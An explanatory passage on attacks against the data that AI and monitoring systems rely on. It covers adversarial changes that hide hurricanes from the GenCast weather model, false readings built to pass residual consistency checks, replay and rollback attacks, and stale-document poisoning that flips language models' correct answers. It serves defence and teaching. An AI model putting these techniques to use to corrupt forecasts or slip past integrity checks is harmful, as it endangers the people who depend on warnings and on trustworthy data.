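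Recorded lidar data would not include a laser pulse that an attacker fires to make a car detect an object that isn't there. A simulation could, if its designers modelled the attacker's laser as well as ordinary objects. On the road, a camera pointed in the same direction might show that the space is empty. The car's software would then have to choose which sensor to rely on, and at night or in heavy rain the camera may be the less reliable one.

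### Small changes to weather observations

An attack on a shared data feed could affect a whole region. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) studies GenCast, a Google weather model trained on past weather. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two, then uses that prediction as an input for the one after it.

GenCast starts from an estimate of conditions on a grid covering the Earth, not directly from satellite or weather station readings. A separate step, data assimilation, produces this estimate by combining those readings with a recent short-term forecast. In the researchers' tests, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values. The estimate is never exact, and an attacker can hide small changes within its normal error.

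To search for the most damaging changes, the researchers ran a simplified version of the forecast, calculated how each input affected the result at the target location, and nudged the inputs to move the forecast towards their goal. They repeated this for 50 rounds, after each one reducing any change that exceeded a size limit. They tested 100 heavily populated places at random times in 2022, altering the data two days before the forecast date.

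| Forecast variable | Added noise needed to predict extreme weather | Average increase in the forecast at the largest noise level (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

In the experiments, the figure of less than 0.1% measures the size of the added noise relative to the typical error of the short-term forecast, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of measurements changed. The method can make tiny changes all over the grid. The researchers consider the noise small enough to come from a single polar-orbiting satellite, because about a hundred weather satellites supply data and each one passes over most of the Earth twice a day.

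They could also hide real storms. Altering data from two and a half days before Hurricane Katrina's peak in 2005 produced a forecast that no longer showed the storm striking New Orleans. The rain from Cyclone Amphan in 2020 disappeared from the forecast for the target region, and the intermediate steps showed the storm weakening plausibly over the ocean. An attempt to hide the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing because it produced summer temperatures of 5–10°C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would probably question.

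Weather services already reject observations that differ too much from neighbouring observations or from the expected value. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender a better test than any real service could have, based on the exact amount of normal noise. The test still detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain.

Still, the simulation made the attacker's job easier in some ways. The researchers altered the finished grid directly, whereas someone who controlled a satellite would have to get the changes through data assimilation. They also needed GenCast's internal parameters, which are public. An attacker who could learn only from a secret model's forecasts would get one attempt every 12 hours, so 1,000 attempts would take 500 days. Weather services also issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until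 people acted on it.

The weakness may not be specific to GenCast. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues used a different method to steer an AI weather forecast towards chosen targets by making small changes to its starting conditions.

A weather service could run a traditional physics-based forecast whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. If only the AI model shows a hurricane, someone should investigate, although the AI model may have predicted a real storm sooner. This check would not catch false data that hides a storm from the AI model, because a calm forecast would not trigger it. Running both models every time would fix this but lose much of the saving in computing time. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted, which is hard to ensure when the satellites belong to many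 countries.

### How a residual check works

A system can check sensors that measure related things against one another. Suppose two tributaries meet above the town. Each has a gauge that measures its flow in cubic metres per second, and a third gauge below the junction should show the sum. If the true flows are 10 and 5, the gauges should read 10, 5 and 15.

Engineers write this relationship as

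*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities (the two tributary flows), *z* is the list of readings and *e* is the list of ordinary measurement errors. The matrix *H* says how the readings depend on the unknowns. For the river,

*z*₁ = *x*₁ + *e*₁  
*z*₂ = *x*₂ + *e*₂  
*z*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*₃

There are three readings for only two unknowns, so the readings can contradict each other. A program looks for the estimate x̂ that fits all three as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values that x̂ implies:

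‖*z* − *H*x̂‖²

The residuals are the differences between each sensor's reading and the value estimated from all the readings together. The program sounds an alarm if their overall size, ‖*z* − *H*x̂‖, exceeds a threshold *τ*.

Now an attacker changes the first reading from 10 to 14. The tributaries add up to 19, but the downstream gauge reports 15. If all three gauges are equally accurate, the best fit spreads this difference of 4 evenly. It estimates the tributary flows as 12⅔ and 3⅔, which gives a total of 16⅓. Each reading is then 4/3 away from its estimate, and the size of the residual is

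√((4/3)² + (4/3)² + (4/3)²) = 4/√3 ≈ 2.3

With a threshold of 1, the alarm sounds, but it doesn't show which gauge is false because all three residuals are equally large. The readings would also be 14, 5 and 15 if the first gauge were right and the downstream one read 4 too low.

### False readings that agree with each other

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat this check. They first presented the attack in 2009, for the meters that control centres use to estimate the state of a power grid. An attacker picks any error *c* to introduce into the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The best fit then moves by exactly *c*, and the residual becomes

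(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the attack doesn't change the residual. The false readings therefore pass at any threshold the original readings would have passed.

To add 4 to the first tributary's reading, the attacker also has to add 4 to the downstream reading. The gauges then read 14, 5 and 19, which add up correctly but don't match the river's actual flow.

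| Reported flows | Estimated tributary flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 15 (true) | 10 and 5 | 0 |
| 14, 5, 15 | 12.7 and 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 14, 5, 19 | 14 and 5 | 0 |
| 14, 1, 15 | 14 and 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the attacker subtracts from one tributary's reading the same amount they add to the other's, so they don't need access to the downstream gauge. An attacker who controls any two of the three gauges can therefore evade the check. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct an error that the check will not detect.

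An attacker may need to control fewer meters in a large network, where each reading depends on only a few of the unknowns. In a simulated power grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed to control just 10 to put a chosen error into one estimate.

The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know *H*, which for a power grid depends on the current layout of the network. That layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre knows it. A river is easier, because anyone with a map can see which tributaries' flows add up. Many grid meters are also in protected substations. The mathematics relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

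A satellite navigation receiver that picks up eight satellites has more measurements than its four unknowns (three position coordinates and its clock error), so it can run a residual check to test whether the measurements agree. This check catches one faulty satellite, but it misses a spoofer who counterfeits all eight signals for a single false position, because those signals agree with each other.

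An attacker who controls only one gauge can still change its reading by a limited amount without raising an alarm. A change of *d* in a single reading produces a residual of *d*/√3, so a threshold of 1 allows a change of up to about 1.7 when the other readings are exact. The team can't set the threshold to zero, because accurate readings also disagree. If the water takes an hour to reach the downstream gauge and the river is rising by 2 cubic metres per second each hour, the downstream reading will be 2 below the sum, which gives a residual of about 1.2 and a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 2 would prevent that alarm but double the change an attacker could make undetected, to about 3.5.

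### Protected and independent sensors

A consistency check can reliably catch tampering only if the sensors that the attacker cannot reach are enough to determine every unknown by themselves. The flood team has two unknown flows, so it needs to protect at least two of its three gauges, and any two will do. If the team protected both tributary gauges, for example, an attacker could change only the downstream reading, and any change would conflict with the other two.

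If the budget covers protecting only one gauge, the choice depends on the decision the readings inform. Protecting the downstream gauge would not stop an attacker from reporting 14, 1 and 15, but the total that reaches the town would still be right.

Extra sensors help only if they are in the right places. A second downstream gauge would leave the same attack open, since readings of 14, 1, 15 and 15 are also consistent. A second gauge on the first tributary would expose the attack by reading 10.

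The sensors being compared must also be independent, so that one false signal cannot fool them all. Two satellite receivers on one ship will agree on the same false position, because a single transmitter fools both. EASA therefore recommends that pilots compare the satellite position with ground-based radio aids, and satellite time with other clocks. It also tells airlines to check that certain backup systems do not rely on satellite navigation before flying into an affected area. Refitting aircraft will take longer. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, says that individual technical solutions for every aircraft type are not possible in the short term.

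The flood service has a similar problem. Its twelve gauges are in different places, but they all send their readings through the water authority's server. Someone who controls that server can replace all twelve readings with false ones that agree, so the twelve gauges protect against this attack no better than one would. The service could add a camera on the town bridge, aimed at a painted depth scale and connected through a separate network. An attacker would then have to falsify the camera's reading as well, perhaps by repainting the scale. On a foggy night, though, the camera might show nothing, and the service would again have only the authority's readings.

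## Stale inputs and how to measure age

Ordinary checks rarely catch stale data, because the data have the right form, come from the right source and were once true. When gauge 7 loses its connection and the authority's server keeps returning 1.2 metres, the reading passes the range rule and, because it doesn't change, the rule against jumps. The April staging test could not have revealed the problem, because it used archived readings, which never arrive late.

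### How old data stay in use

Several common faults leave old data in place:

| Mechanism | In the flood-warning service | Why nothing looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cache, a saved copy that spares a program from fetching the same data again | The service keeps a list of road closures for six hours, and a bridge closes in the second hour | The saved list is complete |
| Late batch | The authority's nightly file of dam levels arrives after the morning forecast has run | Yesterday's file is still there |
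| Stopped job | The program that computes each gauge's three-hour rise crashes, and its last results stay in the table | Every gauge has a plausible value |
| Old search index | A new bulletin reaches the store, but nobody rebuilds the index that the search uses | The search still returns five relevant bulletins |
| Linked databases with separate updates | A family moves, and the authority changes their address but not the list that matches phone numbers to streets | Each database passes its own checks |

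Delays add up along the pipeline. If the nightly file arrives three hours late and the service then caches it for six hours, the forecast may use dam levels nine hours older than the team expects.

### Event time, recording time and processing time

Suppose gauge 7 measures 1.2 metres at 1:45 and then loses its connection. The authority's server stores the reading at 1:47. At 4:00 the flood service fetches it again, computes the features and stamps the new row 4:00. The reading now has three times:

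| Time | Meaning | Gauge 7 | Apparent age at 4:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event time | When the river was at this level | 1:45 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Recording time | When the authority stored the reading | 1:47 | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Processing time | When the service computed the row | 4:00 | 5 minutes |

A rule that rejects rows more than 25 minutes old would catch this fault if it measured age from the event time. If it used the processing time instead, it would keep accepting the row for as long as the service kept recomputing the same old reading.

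Some databases store both the time when a value applies and the time when the system recorded it. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, stresses that the recording time is not necessarily when the world changed. Keeping both times helps engineers investigate a bad decision. For example, a reading measured at 1:45 but recorded at 3:00 could not have informed a warning at 2:00.

Language models can confuse these times too. Web tools often label a page with the date they fetched it, so an old page fetched today has today's date. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its correct revision time, and asked about a date after the newer revision. They then changed only the fetch dates. In one arrangement, they labeled the newer version as fetched on the date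 in the question and the older version as fetched a day later. In the other, they swapped the two fetch dates.

Across 595 pages, the swap lowered the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. On a separate set of 128 pages, the models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points when the prompt told them not to choose by fetch date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers chose the fetch dates themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur in practice. When both dates were months away from the question's date, swapping them had little effect.

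### The age of a reading

Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of research on the subject, define age as

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*)

where *t* is the current time and *u*(*t*) is the time stamp of the newest update received so far. For the flood service, that stamp should be the event time.

If gauge 7 reports every 15 minutes and each reading takes 2 minutes to arrive, the 2:00 reading is 2 minutes old when it arrives at 2:02. It is 17 minutes old when the next reading arrives at 2:17, and the age of the latest available reading drops back to 2 minutes. Plotted over time, this age forms a sawtooth with an average of 9.5 minutes, halfway between 2 and 17.

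When the intervals and delays vary, the average age is

average age = (E[*YT*] + E[*Y*²]/2) / E[*Y*]

Here *Y* is the interval between one update and the next, *T* is the delay before an update arrives, and E means the average. For the regular gauge, the formula gives (15 × 2 + 225/2) / 15, which is again 9.5.

Because the formula squares the interval, irregular updates make data older on average. If the gauge alternates between gaps of 5 and 25 minutes, the average age rises to about 12.8 minutes, but a daily count of readings would not reveal this because the count stays the same.

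The age of a reading also differs from the age of the decision based on it. If the service runs its forecast every 30 minutes, a resident who checks the forecast just before the next run may be relying on a river level that is 47 minutes old.

### Why faster updates can make data older

The obvious remedy is to send readings more often, but this can backfire if they have to wait in a queue. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser worked out the effect in 2012 for a single server that handles updates in the order in which they arrive:

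average age = (1/*μ*)(1 + 1/*ρ* + *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*))

Here *μ* is the average number of updates the server can process per minute, *λ* is the average number that arrive per minute, and *ρ* = *λ*/*μ* is the share of the time that the server is busy. The formula assumes that updates arrive at random moments and that processing times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

The term 1/*ρ* is large when updates are rare, because the server then has nothing new for long periods. The term *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*) is large when the server is nearly always busy, because each update ages in the queue. If processing takes one minute on average, the server can handle 60 updates an hour:

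| Updates per hour | Load (*ρ*) | Average delay per update | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.1 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| 32 | 0.53 | 2.1 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 54 | 0.90 | 10.0 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
| 57 | 0.95 | 20.0 minutes | 20.1 minutes |

The data are freshest when the server is busy 53.17% of the time, according to *On the Age of Information of a Queuing System with Heterogeneous Servers* (2021). Going from 32 updates an hour to 57 makes the data almost six times as old. The table also shows why a short delay doesn't guarantee fresh data. At six updates an hour, each update arrives quickly, but the wait for the next one is long.

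A team could easily make this mistake during a storm by setting every gauge to report more often. The service could avoid the backlog by processing the newest reading first and discarding those it replaces, an approach Yates and colleagues also cover. However, the flood model needs the older readings to compute the three-hour rise, so the service would have to fill them in later.

### Outdated documents in a retrieval store

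A retrieval store can contain a current bulletin and several older versions of it. The search ranks them by similarity to the question, which has little to do with age. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes about a computer service, an earlier one with its port as 8000 and a later one with 8080. Both match a question about the port almost equally well. A program can't easily find the conflict by comparing the notes either, because changing a number alters a sentence less than rewording it does. On average, notes that contradicted an earlier one were more similar to it than notes that restated it.

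*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first about 93% of the time, but the old version usually stayed among the five passages returned. Its presence can matter as much as the order. When the passages showed no dates, two methods put the same passage first for every question, but the one that removed old versions was more accurate by 29.5 points with one answering model and 65.6 with another.

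Removing outdated passages requires a program to recognise that two passages are about the same fact. A common method based on similarity ranked the current version first 86% of the time, but this fell to 51% when later statements used a short form of a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

The largest test of how outdated passages affect answers is *HoH*, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation". Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. A program found the sentences that had changed, and a small language model filtered out changes that only affected wording. A larger model then wrote a question about each changed fact, with both the current and the outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents.

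The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. They told the models the current date, showed when each document had last changed and instructed them to prefer the newest information. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the three, answered 92.6% of questions correctly when it received the right passage and six irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 79.8% correctly, and its share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. Its benchmark score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, fell from 88 to 64.

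The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With just the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84 when the newest came first and 61 when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8 with the newest first and 62 with it last. An operator who sorted passages by date to help one model could therefore make another perform worse.

When the search favoured recent documents, an outdated document appeared in the top five results 50% of the time, down from 88%, but the share of searches that found the right document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

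### Whether newer models do better

HoH tested only Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents for 144 questions and varied what accompanied the correct ones:

| Documents beside the correct ones | Correct answers |
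|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages, and pages on similar but different questions | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about 6 points, roughly half the drop for Llama 3.1 70B on HoH, although the questions and scoring differ. Hu and colleagues argue that tests such as HoH are too easy because a model can usually find the right answer by choosing the newest document. That shortcut fails when a site republishes an old article under a new date, or when the newest page answers a slightly different question.

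Models do much worse when the outdated document is the only one they receive. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Telling a smaller Qwen model to follow the document raised its rate of overturned answers from 37% to 75%, and many real systems instruct the model to answer from the retrieved text.

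Newer models therefore seem better at choosing between an old page and a current one. They can still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one if the search finds only the old page, as it would in the flood service if nobody had rebuilt the index.

### Old files with valid signatures

An attacker can also make data stale on purpose. Suppose the authority signs a bulletin at noon saying that the dam will stay closed, and another at 5 p.m. saying that it will open at 8. Someone who controls the connection can't forge a bulletin, but can still deliver the noon one, which has a valid signature. In a freeze attack, they keep delivering the noon bulletin so that the service never receives the 5 p.m. one. In a rollback attack, the service has already received the 5 p.m. bulletin, and the attacker makes it go back to the noon one.

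Software updates have the same weakness, since an attacker may want a computer to keep an old program with a known flaw. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, deals with it by adding a small signed file, the timestamp file, which expires quickly. An automated process signs a new one at regular intervals. To look for updates, a computer does the following:

1. It notes the time and uses that time for every expiry check in this round.
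2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
3. It compares the file's version number with the last one it accepted. A lower number suggests a rollback attack, and the computer rejects the file. An equal number means that nothing has changed.
4. It checks the expiry date. If the file has expired, the computer stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
5. It uses the hash in the timestamp file to check a second file, the snapshot, which lists the current versions of all the others. This prevents an attacker from combining old and new files that never belonged together.

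If the water authority signed such a file every 10 minutes and made each one valid for 20, an attacker could hide a new bulletin for at most 20 minutes before the service detected that it was no longer receiving current information. The service would still lack the missing bulletin, and TUF's designers accept that someone who controls the connection can always block updates.

Attackers can also exploit version numbers. An attacker who briefly obtains the signing keys could raise the number from 50 to a million, so that the genuine version 51 later looks like a rollback. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the operator replaces the keys, and each computer then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files.

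Expiry checks also need a correct clock. If the flood service set its clock from a spoofed satellite signal that was an hour behind, it would accept files that had expired up to an hour earlier.

### Replayed sensor readings

In a replay attack on a control system, the attacker records a sensor's output during normal operation and plays it back while something else is happening. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) notes that the victim remains unaware of the attack unless the system has a defence against it.

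If the attacker sends the recording over the network, a signed event time can expose it. The reading from a dry Tuesday could not pass as Thursday's, because changing the time would invalidate the signature. The server could also send the gauge a new random number with each request and require the gauge to sign it with the reading. But neither measure helps if the attacker feeds the recording into the gauge's electronics before the gauge timestamps and signs it.

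Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence for this case in 2009. The controller adds small random changes to its own commands and checks whether the sensor reports their effects. Suppose a computer controls the dam's gate, and each extra centimetre of opening adds 0.5 cubic metres per second to the flow below it:

| Random change to the gate | Expected change in flow | Live sensor | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
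| +2 cm | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| −1 cm | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| +1 cm | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| −2 cm | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

Only the live sensor follows the random changes. The program can measure this by multiplying each expected change by the reported one and adding up the results, which gives 2.6 for the live sensor and −0.5 for the recording. It wouldn't help an attacker to use a recording from a day when the controller was already making random changes, because the recording would match that day's sequence and not today's.

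The test signal disturbs the system it protects. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between good control and reliable detection. A smaller signal wastes less water but takes longer to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) cites a scheme that reduces the disturbance by adding the signal only periodically.

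The method works only where the operator can change what the sensor measures. The dam's operator can use it on the flow below the gate, but the flood team cannot change a river's flow 20 kilometres upstream.

### Maximum ages and "still alive" messages

The simplest runtime check for staleness is a maximum age, set separately for each field. A team can derive it from how fast the value changes and how large an error the model can tolerate. For example, if a river never rises faster than 1.2 metres an hour and the forecast can tolerate an error of half a metre, a reading is usable for 25 minutes.

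| Field | Maximum age | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| River level | 25 minutes | It can change by half a metre in that time |
| Road closures | 1 hour | Crews close roads at short notice during storms |
| Residents' phone numbers | 1 month | Few people change their number in a month |
| Height of the flood wall | None, but a new survey every five years | It changes only through building work or damage |

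With a 25-minute limit, the normal peak age of 17 minutes causes no alarm, but one missed reading does, because the age then climbs to 32 minutes. If the mobile network often drops a reading, the team has to choose between frequent alarms and a higher limit that allows larger errors.

An age limit works less well for data that arrive only when something happens. If the last bulletin came at noon, perhaps nothing has changed since, or perhaps the feed has stopped. The authority can send a regular heartbeat message to confirm that the noon bulletin is still the latest. TUF's timestamp file, which is signed regularly, does the same job. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these regular signatures as "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because they address a fairly narrow threat. They can also cause failures, because if the signing program crashes, every computer that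 follows TUF's rules will reject good files.

The heartbeat has to come from the process that produces the data. A message from the authority's web server shows only that the web server is running. The program that collects the gauge readings may have stopped hours ago.

### Old facts that still hold

An age limit treats all data of the same age alike, even if some of it is still true and some is not. A 2009 survey of the flood wall may still be accurate, while a 40-minute-old notice that the bridge is open may already be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues mention a legal example. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. A ten-year age limit would have rejected the decision for most of the time it was good law, and a 50-year limit would have accepted it even after it was overruled.

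*Chronofy* (2026) tested a gradual version of an age limit, a validity score that declines exponentially as a passage gets older. On 897 questions about news, the score did no better than chance at separating Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.479). The test was hard for such a score because all the passages had already been selected as relevant and their ages provided little useful information.

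An expiry date is more informative than an age because someone who knows the subject sets it. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the document stopped applying and one after. When the models saw only the dates, their answers changed little. When the prompt also gave the document's expiry date, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

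Often nobody knows the expiry date in advance. The authority can write that a dam release ends at 11 p.m., but it can't know in the morning that a bridge will close unexpectedly at 3 p.m. When the bridge closes, the authority has to publish a second notice that explicitly replaces the first, and the service has to link the two.

Even the order in which notices arrive may not show which one is current. Suppose the service reads that the bridge is open, then closed, then open again. The authority may have reopened it, or the service may have fetched an old page again. Yadav points out that the sequence is identical in both cases, so no program that sees only the values and their order of arrival can be right in both.

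In Yadav's experiment, a memory system that replaced old values with new ones correctly answered 98.5% of 130 questions about software changes. After the system read the old statements again, its accuracy fell to 10.8%. A rule against restoring any value the system had retired brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but the same rule would reject a genuine reopening of the bridge. Yadav ran each condition once, using a small language model and questions chosen for their clear-cut changes, so the size of the drop may differ in other systems. The argument about the sequence does not depend on these results.

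The service needs evidence of the change itself, such as a signed notice that the authority reopened the bridge at 4:10. Without such evidence, it can check an independent source, such as the camera on the bridge or the road crew. A traffic app that copies its closures from the authority's website is not independent.

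## Statistical tests on incoming data, and their false alarms

The flood service has no camera or road crew to check most of its inputs against, but it can still compare the data as a whole with earlier data that the team trusts. Monitoring tools often compare a reference window, such as gauge 7's readings from past Octobers, with a live window, such as the past week. If the windows differ by more than chance would explain, the tool raises an alarm. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Unlike a schema, it doesn't need a separate rule for each fault.

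### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice for a single feature. It uses the cumulative distribution *F*(*x*), which is the share of values at or below *x*. The test finds the level at which the two windows' cumulative distributions are furthest apart:

*D* = max |*F*<sub>live</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)|

Take the misplaced sensor at gauge 7, whose readings are all 0.9 metres too low. In an ordinary October week, the comparison might look like this:

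| Level | Reference readings at or below it | This week's readings at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 10% | 54% | 0.44 |
| 1.5 m | 30% | 78% | 0.48 |
| 2.0 m | 60% | 92% | 0.32 |
| 2.5 m | 82% | 97% | 0.15 |

Suppose no other level has a larger gap, so *D* is 0.48. When the reference distribution is known and the *n* live values are independent, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36/√*n* only 5% of the time. A week has 672 readings, so the threshold is 0.052 and the test raises an alarm. If the reference is a sample of *m* values, the threshold is slightly higher, at 1.36√(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

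The test has caught a fault that passed every format and range check. But it cannot distinguish a misplaced sensor from a dry week, which would lower the readings in the same way.

### Related readings and repeated tests

The threshold of 0.052 is also too low because the readings are not independent. The river's level at 2:15 is almost the same as at 2:00, so the 672 readings contain much less information than 672 independent ones would. If they held only as much as seven independent readings, one for each day of the week, the threshold would be about 0.5, above the gap of 0.48.

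*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested how the order of data affects detectors that monitor a classifier's errors. It set the alarm thresholds on shuffled data, in which neighbouring items are unrelated. On two real data streams in their natural order, these thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds set on data in natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the changes they were meant to find. The relation between neighbouring items explained only part of the problem, because the streams also contained real drift.

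Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the flood team tests 12 gauges every day at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises each gauge's threshold from 1.36/√*n* to about 1.76/√*n*. The gap then has to be 29% larger to trigger an alarm, so the team will miss some faults it would otherwise have caught.

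Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms from five detectors over 30 simulated days without drift, using census data with 14 features. One of them, the population stability index (PSI), is popular in credit scoring. It sorts values into groups, here 10, and adds up the changes in the groups' shares:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of group *i* in the reference and live windows. By convention, a score above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 items a day, chance alone produces an average score of about 0.18 per feature, so at least one of the 14 features will nearly always score above 0.2.

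| Items per day | Days with a false alarm, PSI | Days with a false alarm, KS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.4 of 30 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The figures are averages over five repetitions. KS also had the best balance between false alarms and detection, raising alarms on up to 90% of the days when Singh had shifted people's ages. Real use would probably produce more false alarms, because each day's items in the test were random draws from the reference data, without weekends, seasons or holidays. The paper concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but its detailed tables give the same counts with and without the correction.

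### Tests for data with many features

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose a fault delays gauge 7's readings by a day. Their distribution over a month hardly changes, so a KS test detects nothing. But gauge 7's readings no longer rise at the same time as those from gauge 6, just upstream, and only a test that uses both gauges' readings together could detect that.

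Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing whole items, such as the readings from all 12 gauges at one moment. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of items a similarity score, near 1 if they are almost identical and near 0 if they are very different. The test then calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the live window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

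If both windows come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result can be by chance, the program pools the items, divides them at random into two new windows and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

Another method trains a classifier to distinguish reference items from live ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on items it was not trained on, the two windows differ. A third method reduces each item to a few numbers, then tests those numbers.

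### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many combinations of these methods on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the images by adding noise, rotating, moving or enlarging them, removing images of one class, and making adversarial changes, small alterations calculated to mislead a classifier. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran the tests on samples of between 10 and 10,000 live images.

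The best method uses the outputs of an ordinary image classifier, which gives each image 10 probabilities, one per class. The method runs a KS test on each class's probabilities and applies the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | Changes detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on a classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on every pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
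| MMD on the pixels | 28% | 55% | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to separate the windows | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The result is convenient because many AI systems already contain a classifier whose outputs a team can monitor. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of changes that affected all of them but only 54% of those that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when a change affects few images. They also state that their approach is not a defence against a worst-case attacker, who could alter the images without changing the classifier's outputs.

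Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this study and obtained detection rates within about 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average. They then tried five tests on 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. The data did not record true outcomes, so they gave each row an artificial yes-or-no label and changed the labeling rule partway through.

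When the new rule altered 5.2% to 10.3% of all labels, a fast approximation of MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected windows and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When it altered 0.29% to 0.57%, the same test detected nothing. Each window had about 2.75 million rows, so a large sample was not enough to make small changes detectable. The study used one table, ran each scenario once, and did not test changes between these two ranges.

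The KS test raised an alarm in every window, changed or not. The researchers had included columns of identification numbers and taken the reference and live samples from different parts of the data. The identification numbers alone produced a gap of about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the altered labels. This is mainly evidence about how to set up the test. The flood team would get the same constant alarm if it tested the serial numbers of its bulletins, because every new number is higher than all the old ones.

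### Why a few planted items escape

An attacker usually needs far fewer items than these experiments altered. Suppose planted items make up a share ε of the live data. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes such data as a mixture:

*F*<sub>live</sub> = (1 − ε)*F* + ε*G*

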